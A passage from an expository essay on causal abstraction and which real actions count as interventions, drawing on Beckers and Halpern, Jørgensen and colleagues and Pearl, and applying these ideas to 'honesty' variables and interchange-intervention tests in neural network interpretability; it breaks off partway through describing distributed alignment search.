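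The map ω also has to meet two requirements. It must be surjective, meaning that every permitted high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. Without this, the high-level model could make predictions about actions that nobody can carry out. It must also preserve order. Write i ≤ j if j sets everything that i sets, to the same values, and perhaps sets other variables too. Then i ≤ j must imply ω(i) ≤ ω(j). Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the following diagram then commutes:

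Low level: P_X → P_X^do(i) → P_X^do(j)

High level: P_Y → P_Y^do(ω(i)) → P_Y^do(ω(j))

The arrows are interventions, and τ maps each distribution in the upper row to the one below it. The diagram commutes if applying τ before or after any of the interventions gives the same distribution.

The order requirement excludes some high-level models whose distributions all match, because they don't allow the same sequences of actions as the low-level model. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 makes it 0. In the low-level model, someone who has set X₂ to 0 can then set X₁ to 0 as well. In the high-level model, they have already set the sum to 1 and would have to undo that before setting it to 0.

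Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that when several low-level causes influence several low-level effects linearly, the average cause has one definite effect on the average effect if every cause has the same total influence. In the cholesterol model, those influences are 2 and −1. If both were 2, total cholesterol would have one definite effect. The theorem covers only interventions that set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. Setting one cause alone doesn't fix the average, because the other causes can still vary.

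Another of their theorems allows a modeller to delete any variable that no permitted intervention directly sets. So if people only intervene on the posts, the recommender's diagram without a node for the user's opinions is an exact transformation of the fuller one. But that smaller diagram left out an incentive, so a safety researcher can't conclude that a diagram shows every incentive that matters just because it is an exact transformation.

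### Why the condition is too weak

Beckers and Halpern argue that an exact transformation can relate two models that clearly don't describe the same thing. Their first example uses two unrelated models. In each, one noise setting has probability 1 and the only permitted intervention is to leave the system alone, so the model has one possible outcome. If τ maps every state of the first model to the outcome of the second, the second is an exact transformation of the first. A similar map makes the first an exact transformation of the second. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution over the low-level noise, some distribution over the high-level noise makes the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one.

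A modeller can still cheat by choosing a convenient ω, the map between the two models' interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two yes-or-no variables. X₁ causes X₂ in the first model, but neither variable affects the other in the second. Suppose the first model permits only setting X₁, and the second permits only setting both variables to the same value. If ω matches setting X₁ to a value with setting both variables to that value, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ in only one of them.

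Their solution is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention counts as do(Y = y) if τ maps all the low-level states that agree with it, including those the model's functions rule out, onto exactly the high-level states in which Y is y. By this rule, setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 counts as setting the total to 1. Setting LDL to 1 and leaving HDL alone counts as doing nothing, because the total could still have any value. Yet this intervention raises heart disease, so total cholesterol fails in a second way.

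A high-level model can also include states that correspond to nothing in the low-level system. For example, a causal model of a language model might include a variable for "lying mode" even though no state of the network counts as having that mode on. The causal model could then predict anything about lying mode without contradicting the network. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring τ to be surjective, which means that every high-level state has at least one low-level state that maps to it.

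They call the result of these changes a τ-abstraction. The two routes must now agree for each setting of the noise, so no probabilities are needed. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) applies the same standard to a medical treatment that comes in several versions. A modeller may merge the versions into one variable if each individual would have the same outcome under every version, but not if only the population averages are equal.

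The first of two stricter notions, strong abstraction, requires that every high-level intervention be possible and that the match hold for every low-level intervention that translates into a high-level one. Some useful models don't meet these requirements. For example, a physicist might summarise a falling object's mass, velocity and height by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone counts as doing nothing at the high level, since every pair of energies remains possible, but it changes both energies. Beckers and Halpern keep this model as an ordinary abstraction by permitting only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

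In another example, the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a picture. The two halves share a quarter of the picture, so the value of one count limits the values to which the other can be set. Two concepts that depend on some of the same activations could limit each other in the same way.

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. The modeller may ignore any low-level variables left over. Beckers and Halpern expect this notion to be the most useful in practice, and conjecture that, with a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that it classifies as strong but not constructive. If such cases are common in neural networks,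 a researcher who looks only for separate groups of units could miss high-level variables that meet every other requirement.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring many of these definitions into one mathematical framework. They add an even stricter one, which requires the high-level model to match the results of interventions and each of its functions to correspond to a part of the low-level model. They also report that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation. Anyone who claims that a causal graph is an abstraction of a network therefore has to specify which definition they mean, since the weakest would let a model of one system count as an abstraction of an unrelated system.

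### Measuring how far a summary is off

Few summaries of a real system will be exact, and Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be better than an accurate but complicated one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) describes an error measure for a related family of abstractions. The error is the largest distance between the distributions from the two routes, across every choice of which high-level variables to set and which to measure.

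We can calculate a similar error for cholesterol, using the gap between actual and predicted average heart disease as the distance. Setting LDL to x and HDL to y gives an average of 2x − y, while the analyst's model predicts (x + y)/2, so the gap is 1.5 times the difference between x and y. If both values must be between 0 and 1, the largest gap is 1.5. No other prediction for a total of 1 could reduce it, because the average can be as low as −1 or as high as 2, and 1/2 is midway between them. If the values can range from −10 to 10, the largest gap is 30. An error figure therefore means little without the range of interventions it covers.

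*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to approximate abstractions. The size of the error again depends on how one measures distance between high-level states. One theorem covers approximate abstractions in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. If a further consistency condition holds, one can alter the low-level model's functions so that the high-level model becomes an exact abstraction of the altered model.

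Replacing the coefficients 2 and −1 in the cholesterol model with 1/2 and 1/2 makes the analyst's model exact by treating HDL as harmful. An approximation can therefore be acceptable on average but have the wrong sign for the effect of a particular action. The time needed to find the altered model grows with the number of permitted interventions multiplied by the number of noise settings. A network's inputs serve as the noise, and even a thousand yes-or-no inputs have too many combinations to list, so the theorem is of little direct help for a large network.

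### What this requires of "honesty"

Suppose a researcher draws a causal graph of a coding assistant with an arrow from "honesty" to "the user finds out about the bug". To justify the honesty node, they need an abstraction map that assigns a level of honesty to each state of the network. Every permitted way of raising honesty to a given level must have the same effect on whether the user finds out.

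Honesty could easily fail to have one definite effect. Suppose the assistant counts as more honest if it makes fewer false statements or volunteers more relevant facts. One change to the network stops it from falsely claiming that its code works, so it says nothing about the code. Another leads it to mention the bug. Both changes might raise the honesty score by the same amount, but the user learns about the bug only after the second. The researcher could split honesty into two variables, as doctors did with cholesterol, but would then have to check whether each has one definite effect.

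Honesty can meet this requirement even if it is spread across the network and different ways of raising it have different side effects. For example, one intervention might make the assistant curt and another might make it chatty. This difference matters only if the graph includes the assistant's tone or something that the tone affects.

Jørgensen and colleagues use honesty to show how unclear it can be which actions count as interventions. Developers might try to make a model more honest by training it on people's ratings of its answers, or by constitutional AI, in which a model helps to judge answers against written principles. Researchers in an established experimental science might share an intuition about whether two procedures carry out the same intervention, but Jørgensen and colleagues think no such shared intuition exists here. A causal theory of a language model would have to state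 which actions count and how they may affect the model's other attributes, and such a rule is hard to write without making it circular.

Training changes a network's weights, while steering changes its activations during a single run. A low-level model that contains only activations can't represent training. The researcher would need a model that also includes the weights as variables, and honesty would have to have the same effect whether someone raised it by training or by steering.

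The condition is easier to meet when fewer interventions are permitted. In the two-unit network, if the only permitted intervention adds the same amount to both units, c has one definite effect: raising c by 1 raises the output by 1/2. A researcher who steers "honesty" in only one way, at one layer, can also get a definite effect because there is no other intervention to compare it with. When researchers test a high-level model on a real network, their result covers only the interventions they tried or had good reason to include.

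The condition also assumes a trusted low-level model. LDL is itself a summary of many arrangements of molecules, so one could ask whether it has one definite effect, and then ask the same about the variables below it. The LessWrong post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* suggests stopping at a model that people already trust, such as one from physics or a computation. Neural networks suit this approach because their weights and activations provide such a model. But in the coding example, the node "the user finds out about the bug" concerns a person, and nobody has a comparably complete low-level model of people.

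### Variables that are good enough for a purpose

One reply is that every science chooses its variables and none has perfect ones. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), the philosopher James Woodward accepts that researchers who use different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what, but he holds that some choices are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for making them. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, which discusses cholesterol, obesity and race, treats the choice as "a highly pragmatic issue", since the same variables may suit one study and not another. For example, total cholesterol would be a good variable for studying a disease that depended only on the total.

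This seems right, and it removes one objection to using "honesty" as a variable, because the word doesn't need to refer to a single thing in every network and for every purpose. A rough honesty score may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot will make fewer false statements to customers.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that Woodward's 2003 account of explanation doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it can't show why a high-level explanation is ever better than a detailed one. Abstraction conditions supply some of these constraints. For example, they exclude total cholesterol as a variable for heart disease, whatever anyone's preferences are. But they don't determine which of the remaining variables to use, and Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that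 their work offers no criterion for choosing. In the two-unit network, the variable 2a − b has a definite effect on the output only because it is the output.

The comparison with other sciences is also less reassuring when the purpose is safety. Trials with different diets produced conflicting results, which exposed the problem with treating total cholesterol as a single causal variable. A developer who relies on "honesty" often wants to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried, so conflicting results may not appear until the developer is already depending on the prediction.

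Training makes this worse, because it can favour one way of changing a variable over the others. Suppose developers reward the two-unit network for a high value of c, and another part of the reward favours a low output. Increasing b achieves both. The output then falls by 1 for each unit that c rises, although we would have predicted a rise of 1/2 from the ordinary data. That prediction assumed that a and b would keep contributing equally, but the reward favours increasing b. Developers who train on an honesty score take the same risk if the score combines things with different effects and the rest of the reward favours one of them.

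## Which real actions count as interventions

When a causal model's prediction fails, the modeller can defend the model by saying that the action wasn't the intervention it describes. In the two-unit network, training that raised the sum c through b made the output fall, although we had used the ordinary data to predict a rise. A defender of the graph c → output could reply that the training also changed how the output responds to c, so it wasn't an intervention on c alone and the graph made no prediction about it. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the usual definition of an intervention always allows this reply.

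### Omar and Sofia

The paper begins with an imagined conversation between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that no hidden cause affects both, but he doesn't know whether A causes B or B causes A, because either graph fits his data. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to check by fixing B at 5. If she is right, A will keep its usual distribution. If B causes A, the average of A will move to 2.5.

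On Omar's first attempt, B still varies, so Sofia asks him to try again. On his second, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia tells him that he intervened on A as well. On his third, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia concludes that A causes B, as she had said.

But Sofia would have rejected any other result. Her prediction has become the claim that if Omar fixes B at 5 without changing the distribution of A, B will be 5 and the distribution of A will be unchanged. That is true whichever way the arrow points. A rival who thinks that B causes A could protect that view the same way, by saying that Omar's third attempt must have intervened on A too, since otherwise A would have averaged 2.5.

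### Interpretations and valid models

Jørgensen and colleagues make the problem precise by separating the world from the model. The world consists of a list of actions, including doing nothing, and the distribution of the measured variables after each action. They assume nothing about how the world produces those distributions. The model consists of a causal graph, a conditional distribution for each variable given its direct causes, and a list of interventions.

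An interpretation of actions connects the two. For each action, it specifies which of the listed interventions the action counts as. An action can count as one intervention, several or none, and doing nothing always counts as none. A model that fits the observations is interventionally valid under an interpretation if, for every action a and every listed intervention d,

if a counts as d, then P(Z after a) = P(Z in the model under d)

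where Z is the set of variables in the model. A single action that breaks this rule refutes the model under that interpretation.

Validity requires more than finding an intervention that matches each result afterwards. If a graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, we can always find an intervention that matches exactly, by replacing each variable's conditional distribution with the one observed after the action. Both of Omar's graphs have all these arrows, so both can reproduce the result of every action he took.

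The definition of an intervention suggests an obvious interpretation. In a model, intervening on X replaces the rule for X and leaves the other rules as they were. So we might say that an action counts as this intervention if it does three things:

- It gives X the distribution that the intervention specifies.
- It leaves the way every other variable depends on its direct causes unchanged.
- It creates no dependence that the graph rules out.

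Together, these conditions determine the joint distribution of all the variables, and it is the one the model predicts. An action therefore counts as an intervention exactly when the model's prediction comes true. Under this interpretation, which Jørgensen and colleagues call circular, every model that fits the observations is valid, and no experiment can refute any of them.

Philosophers have long discussed a related circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of theories that explain causation through manipulation have judged them by whether they define causation without relying on causal notions, while statisticians have generally not aimed for such a definition. Statisticians can do without one, but a rule under which no experiment could have favoured Sofia's graph over its reverse is a more serious problem for them.

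### Four requirements that lead back to the circle

One might hope to find a better interpretation by listing what a reasonable one should do. Jørgensen and colleagues take for granted that an action must at least give the intervened variables the distribution that the intervention specifies. They then consider four further requirements:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
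- **D2.** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- **D4.** An action that creates a dependence ruled out by the graph doesn't count as any intervention.

Each of the four conditions seems sensible, but any interpretation that meets them all provably agrees with the circular one on every action that changes the distribution.

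Omar's second attempt, which fixed B at 5 and A at 1, illustrates the proof. Suppose an interpretation counts it as do(B = 5) in Sofia's model. Her model also contains the intervention do(A = 1, B = 5), which predicts exactly what Omar saw. If we add that intervention to the list, D1 requires the attempt to count as it. By D3, the attempt must still count as do(B = 5). But the model predicts different results for these two interventions, which D2 forbids. So the attempt can't have counted as do(B = 5).

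The general proof follows the same steps. If an action counts as an intervention d, then by D4 its result fits the graph, so some intervention b in the model, perhaps on every variable at once, reproduces that result. After we add b to the list, the action counts as both b and d, so the model must predict the same result for both, which is the result the action produced. An action can therefore count as d only if its result is the one the model predicts for d. Conversely, D1 ensures that every action with that result counts as d.

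### Three ways out

An interpretation that allows experiments to refute models has to give up at least one of D1–D4. Jørgensen and colleagues construct one that gives up only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful. Giving up only D4 doesn't help with graphs like Omar's, which have an arrow between every pair of variables and so don't rule out any dependence. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore concentrate on D1 and D2.

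One option is to count actions only as perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. This gives up D1. In the cholesterol case, someone defending a model that uses total cholesterol could say that a diet changed both the total and how heart disease responds to it. Changing that response is an imperfect intervention, because heart disease still depends on the total. If only perfect interventions are allowed, the diet counts only as raising the total, and the wrong prediction refutes the model.

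An action could instead count as an intervention on a variable whenever it sets that variable as specified and changes its value, whatever happens to the other variables. This gives up D2, because an action that fixes both A and B now counts as fixing A, as fixing B and as fixing both. A model passes if every available action behaves like an intervention on a single variable. If describing some action requires an intervention on two variables, the model fails for some choice of list.

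The last option is to start from the single-variable rule but count only the simplest of the actions that qualify, which gives up both D1 and D2. Jørgensen and colleagues motivate this with an inactive person who wonders how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. A researcher pays similar people to smoke for a week, but these people also start a strict exercise routine to offset the harm. The researcher then learns little about how smoking affects the heart, and a natural explanation is that smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking. The researcher can't require everything else to stay the same, because smokers also take breaks and carry lighters.

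We can apply each rule to Omar's three attempts, assuming that do(B = 5) is the only intervention on the list and that fixing B alone is simpler than fixing both quantities.

| Rule | Model in which A causes B | Model in which B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | passes | passes |
| Perfect interventions only | passes | passes |
| Single-variable | fails | fails |
| Simplest action | passes | fails |

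Under the single-variable rule, Omar's third attempt, which fixed both quantities, counts as do(B = 5). It refutes Sofia's model because A was then always 1. Under the perfect-intervention rule, the attempt counts as an intervention on both quantities because A no longer varied with B, so it doesn't refute the rival model. Omar could refute the rival model under this rule by raising the average of A by 1 instead. If A really causes B, the average of B also rises by 1. In the rival model, this counts as an intervention on B, provided that intervention is on the list, and the model predicts that A will rise by only 1/2.

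Only the simplest-action rule gives the verdict Sofia wanted, and it does so because we assumed a ranking of Omar's actions. That ranking has to come from outside the model. If we ranked actions by how many of the model's variables they intervene on, Omar's third attempt would count as intervening on two under the rival's account, so the ranking wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The single-variable rule can even favour the wrong arrow. In another example from the same paper, a yes-or-no variable Z₁ causes another, Z₂, but every available action has a side effect. For example, an action that fixes Z₂ at 1 also raises the probability that Z₁ is 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. These side effects are exactly what we would expect if Z₂ caused Z₁. Under the single-variable rule, the model with the true arrow fails and the reversed model passes for every list of interventions. The result depends on the side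 effects being just the right size, but it shows that we can infer the wrong graph from experiments when each of our actions has an unnoticed side effect.

### Six positions

A small game shows how much depends on the measure of simplicity. A player can stand in one of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Odd-numbered positions give a reward of +1, and even-numbered positions give −1. When nobody interferes, the player picks a position at random.

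Suppose a modeller records only which side a player visits and the reward. In the data, the reward is +1 on two thirds of visits to the left and one third of visits to the right. The modeller draws the graph side → reward and predicts that a player who is made to go left will get +1 with probability 2/3.

A player told to stand in position 1 goes left and always earns +1. Under the single-variable rule, this instruction counts as do(side = left), so the result refutes the model. The modeller might object that standing in position 1 is an oddly specific way of going left. If less specific actions count as simpler, the simplest way to go left is to choose among positions 1, 2 and 3 at random. The player then earns +1 with probability 2/3, and the model passes the test.

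Now suppose that simplicity means taking fewer steps. From the starting point, positions 2 and 5 are two steps away and the others are three. The simplest way to go left is then to walk to position 2, which always gives −1, so the model fails. The simplest way to go right is to walk to position 5, which always gives +1, so a player who takes the shortest route should go right, but would go left if they followed the model.

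Jørgensen and colleagues present both measures as ways to make the rule precise, and neither is strange. Someone who knows that players will be tired has a reason to prefer the count of steps, because it describes how they will go left. That reason comes from knowledge of the players, which the graph doesn't contain.

### Raising honesty by training

The same choice arises when developers make a language model more honest by training it on people's ratings or by constitutional AI. Suppose both procedures raise the coding assistant's honesty score by 20 points, and the researcher predicts from the graph that 20 per cent more users will then find out about a bug. Suppose also that training on ratings has this effect but constitutional AI doesn't change how many users find out, because it only stops the assistant from making false claims.

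The researcher could say that constitutional AI also made the assistant more reticent, so it wasn't an intervention on honesty alone. But if the only evidence of reticence is that users didn't hear about the bug, this reply, like Sofia's to Omar, relies on the disputed outcome. A better reply would measure reticence independently of that outcome. For example, the researcher could decide before the experiment that a training procedure counts as raising honesty only if the assistant volunteers as many facts as before on a separate set of questions. An experiment could then refute the graph, though the graph would make no prediction about procedures that fail this check.

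None of the three rules avoids this work. Under the single-variable rule, both procedures count and the graph fails. The perfect-intervention rule may leave no procedures whose effects the graph could predict. If the graph has an arrow from the topic of conversation to honesty, and the trained assistant is still more honest about some topics than others, neither procedure is a perfect intervention on honesty. The simplest-action rule needs a measure of simplicity, which could plausibly be the amount of human labour or the size of the change to the network's weights. A procedure that needs few human ratings might change the weights a great deal, so the choice of measure could decide whether the graph fails, as it did in the game.

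Jørgensen and colleagues note that the problem becomes more pressing when a language model proposes experiments, a human carries them out, and the model then judges whether the results refute a theory. The model and the human are less likely than two human colleagues to agree on what it means to change only one thing.

### Pearl's effect without a manipulation

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman objected to studies of obesity's effect on mortality because those studies don't specify how people's body mass index would change. Two people could reach the same index by different methods and face different risks of death. On this view, researchers should ask about the effects of diets or sugary drinks instead of the effect of obesity. Hernán later questioned whether causal models that assign effects to states like obesity are always scientifically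 meaningful.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) describes an ideal change and never referred to any particular method. The change sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. He imagines "Lady Nature" raising the fat content of one muscle by 1 per cent without touching diet or exercise. People who want to know the effect of changing obesity by a particular method can define a separate operator for that method.

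Pearl's best example is air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, and each of these might have side effects. People still speak sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl adds that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and doctors would have no reason to measure it. An earlier version on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015), compares their objection to saying that stars don't move because telescopes have flaws.

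This reply deals well with side effects that bypass the variable, such as a diet that protects the heart without affecting weight, but it does less to resolve ambiguity in the variable itself. The ride depends on the gas in a tyre mainly through its pressure, however that pressure was produced. Total cholesterol is different because its effect on the heart depends on how much is LDL and how much is HDL, so even an ideal intervention to raise the total would have to specify which to raise. Pearl seems to recognise this problem, since he accepts that body mass index is a coarse proxy and says that a list of many factors should ideally describe obesity. His argument assumes that we have such a list, but nobody has one for honesty.

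A claim about the effect of a variable that no available action can set also needs some connection to evidence. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) gives several such connections. Suppose a diet affects life expectancy only by changing cholesterol. In a linear model, if the diet changes cholesterol by a and each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b, the diet's total effect is a × b. If b is zero, the diet can't change life expectancy, and neither can any future drug that works only through cholesterol. Knowing b therefore helps someone choose among treatments even if nobody can set cholesterol directly.

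Pearl also describes indirect tests. Suppose a diet I affects Y only through X, and a hidden factor influences both the choice of diet and Y. Under these assumptions, researchers can calculate the diet's effect on Y from observational data alone, then compare it with the result of a trial that assigns the diet at random. If the two results differ, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, so the claim about X loses its support. Pearl compares this to the discovery of Neptune through its effect on the orbit of Uranus.

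These tests answer the worry that nobody could refute a claim about do(X). They rely on randomly assigning diets, which everyone accepts as an intervention on diet. They also need assumptions about how that action affects the outcome, and for training a language model those assumptions are in dispute. Pearl writes that if a treatment has a larger effect than its influence on X can explain, we can safely attribute much of that effect to side effects. This inference is sound if we have established the effect of X independently. Otherwise it is the same move Sofia made when Omar fixed both quantities.

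Jørgensen and colleagues also question Pearl's account of what makes an intervention minimal. He and David Galles once suggested measuring the distance between two possible worlds by the smallest number of local interventions needed to turn one into the other. But those are interventions in the causal model, so a modeller who uses this distance to decide which actions count as interventions is relying on the circular interpretation again.

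### Not only a problem for causal graphs

Claims about what would happen if something were so raise the same difficulty, even without a graph. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that a party might have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if both Otto and Anna had come. Otto comes in both cases, so the first claim can't cover every way he might have come. Robert Stalnaker and Lewis proposed that such a claim is about the possible world most like ours in which he comes. This resembles the simplest-action rule, and philosophers have found it just as hard to say what makes one world more similar to ours than another.

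A researcher gains nothing by dropping the graph and saying in English that more users would hear about bugs if the assistant were more honest, because that sentence still leaves open how the assistant would have become more honest. Pearl has argued that his models don't rely on similarity between worlds, because they rest on the mechanisms that produce those worlds. He is right about calculations inside a model. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that using the model to predict the effect of a real action may require a judgement of similarity or simplicity, and that writing do(x) for both the calculation and the action makes this easy to miss.

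### Starting from the actions

Another approach starts with a list of actions and derives the graph from it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, describe a box with several meters and the same number of knobs. If we can open the box and follow the wires, we may find that a certain knob acts directly on a certain voltage. If we can't, we have to judge from the readings whether the knob affects the other voltages only through that one, and this judgement presupposes a causal graph.

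Their solution is to declare some actions elementary. A graph is then correct if it fits the observations, each elementary action changes how exactly one variable depends on its direct causes, and every variable has at least one such action. The arrows therefore depend partly on how an outside agent can act on the system, so agents with different controls could draw different graphs. They think this suits quantities such as a country's national product, whose causes can't be traced through physical connections.

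Jørgensen and colleagues find the last condition too strict. A doctor's graph of treatment, recovery and age may be good even though no action changes a patient's age. For language models, the larger difficulty is choosing the elementary actions. A single weight update, a complete training run and a change to the prompt are all candidates, and they may give different graphs. Still, the approach has the advantage of making developers list the elementary actions before they draw any arrows.

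Measurement can also make it harder to tell which variable an action changes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that the temperature around a weather sensor normally matches the temperature of the whole region. Warming only the air around the sensor breaks this match and has little effect on tomorrow's weather. Similarly, training an assistant on the questions in an honesty test could raise its score without making it more honest elsewhere.

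Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask when a person may treat the options they actually have as interventions. In their example, a novelist has data suggesting that romance sells better than science fiction. The data record the genre a bookseller assigns, but the novelist can only decide to try writing a romance, and an experienced science fiction writer might write a bad one. Someone could also write an obvious science fiction novel designed to make the bookseller's algorithm label it romance, and nobody should expect a causal graph of genre and sales to predict how well it would sell.

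They don't think a modeller has to list every consequence of an action. For example, a new diet leads people down different supermarket aisles, which we can safely ignore. Instead, they give conditions under which treating an option as an intervention is justified. The main one is precedent, the assumption that "what I can do has been done before, and its consequences observed". They combine it with a pattern of independence in the data and a technical assumption related to the idea that separate causal mechanisms don't depend on each other in a finely tuned way.

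Many writers have changed genre, so the novelist can plausibly rely on precedent. This is much less plausible for a developer with a new training method or a model that can do things earlier models couldn't. The developer can run small trials first, but has to assume that the full training run will resemble them.

### Where the regress stops

The abstraction conditions include a map from low-level interventions to high-level ones, but Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this only moves the question of which real actions count as interventions down a level. To know whether a diet counts as raising total cholesterol, we would first have to know which intervention on LDL and HDL it counts as. If we try to answer that with still smaller variables, the same question arises for them.

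They also show that a valid abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is equally likely to take each value, and the only actions set it to a chosen value. A high-level model represents the four values as 00, 01, 10 and 11, using two independent random digits. This model is a τ-abstraction of the original, because setting the number counts as setting both digits. But under the single-variable rule, setting the number to 1 also counts as setting the second digit to 0. The high-level model then predicts that the first digit will stay random, when it is always 0.

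Moving to a higher level can also repair a model. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each add to X₃, and some available actions set both X₁ and X₂. The detailed model fails under the single-variable rule, because setting both also counts as setting X₁ alone. If we keep only the sum of X₁ and X₂, each of these actions is an intervention on a single variable, and the model with the sum and X₃ passes. So ease of understanding is not the only reason to use high-level variables, although this higher-level model is not a τ-abstraction of the detailed one.

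In a neural network, the regress can stop at the activations, because it is clear what overwriting one means. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore accept the circular interpretation at this level. Other causal models of the activations would also pass under that interpretation, but we already know from the network's construction which one is right. They regard this as an exception among the systems people model. Knowing how to overwrite activations also doesn't settle which edits count as changes to "honesty".

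## Testing whether a neural network carries a high-level variable

Researchers usually set a high-level variable in a neural network by copying its value from another run. They run the network on one input, record the activations where they think the variable is, and paste them into a run on a different input. They then check whether the output changes the way it would in a simple algorithm that contains the variable.

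### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers, each from 0 to 9. Suppose the network always gives the right total, and we want to know whether it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, as a person might.

The first step is to write the person's method as a causal model:

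S = x + y
total = S + z

The second step is to match the model's variables to parts of the network. The model's inputs and output match the network's. For the partial sum S, the researcher has to guess a location L, such as a group of neurons in one layer.

The third step is to make the same swap in the causal model and the network. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the causal model, S is 9 on the source. If we set S to 9 while the model processes the base, the total is 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, we record the activations at L on the source, run the network on the base, replace the activations at L with the recorded ones and let the computation finish. This is an interchange intervention. If L plays the role of S, the network will also output 12.

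If the output stays at 6, L probably doesn't affect it. An output of 9 would be consistent with L holding only the first number (4 + 2 + 3), and 15 with L holding the whole total.

There are only 1,000 possible inputs, so a researcher could try all one million pairs of base and source. If every pair matches, and the same holds for the location assigned to z, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, with a separate group of neurons for each variable.

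The activations at L on (4, 5, 6) count as 9 because the algorithm's partial sum is 9 on that input, so the researcher doesn't have to work out how the network encodes 9. Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* that this rule assigns no value to activations that no input produces. For example, in the three-neuron network that finds a maximum, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, so the test doesn't cover setting both to 5.

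Unlike a probe, the swap also shows whether the later layers use what L holds.

### Scoring the match

Large networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's / swaps tried

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and interchange intervention accuracy equals the network's ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, it is a stricter measure. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, a network can do its task perfectly and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy. Such a network gets the right answers in some way other than the proposed algorithm.

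Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known algorithm solves the task by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. BERT, a pretrained language model further trained on this task, got 88 per cent of new examples right, while a simpler network got 46 per cent. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed the algorithm's structure, but revealed no such structure in the simpler network.

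Developers can also use the swaps in training. They would train the adding network both to add ordinary inputs and to output 12 after the swap above, so that L comes to hold the partial sum. They then wouldn't have to search for the variable afterwards. But Geiger and colleagues observed in 2025 that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or training objective designed around interpretability, so researchers who study such models have to search for the variables.

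### Variables spread across neurons

A search through groups of neurons can miss a variable that is present. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden neurons:

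h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose we match the first input's truth value to h₁ and the second's to h₂. We run the base input (0, 1), but replace the value matched to h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1). The algorithm now has two true values, so it returns "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false".

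Of the 16 combinations of base and source, only this one fails. The accuracy for swapping h₁ is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, even though neither neuron holds a single truth value. The score is high because the algorithm usually returns "false". A network that always output "false" would score 12/16.

Each neuron holds a mixture of both truth values, because the pair (h₁, h₂) is (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the pair back recovers x₁ as the first coordinate and x₂ as the second. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". With this rotation, all 16 swaps match.

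The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that parts of them can be matched to high-level variables. (The name has nothing to do with AI alignment.) In this network we could find the rotation from the weights. In a larger one, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
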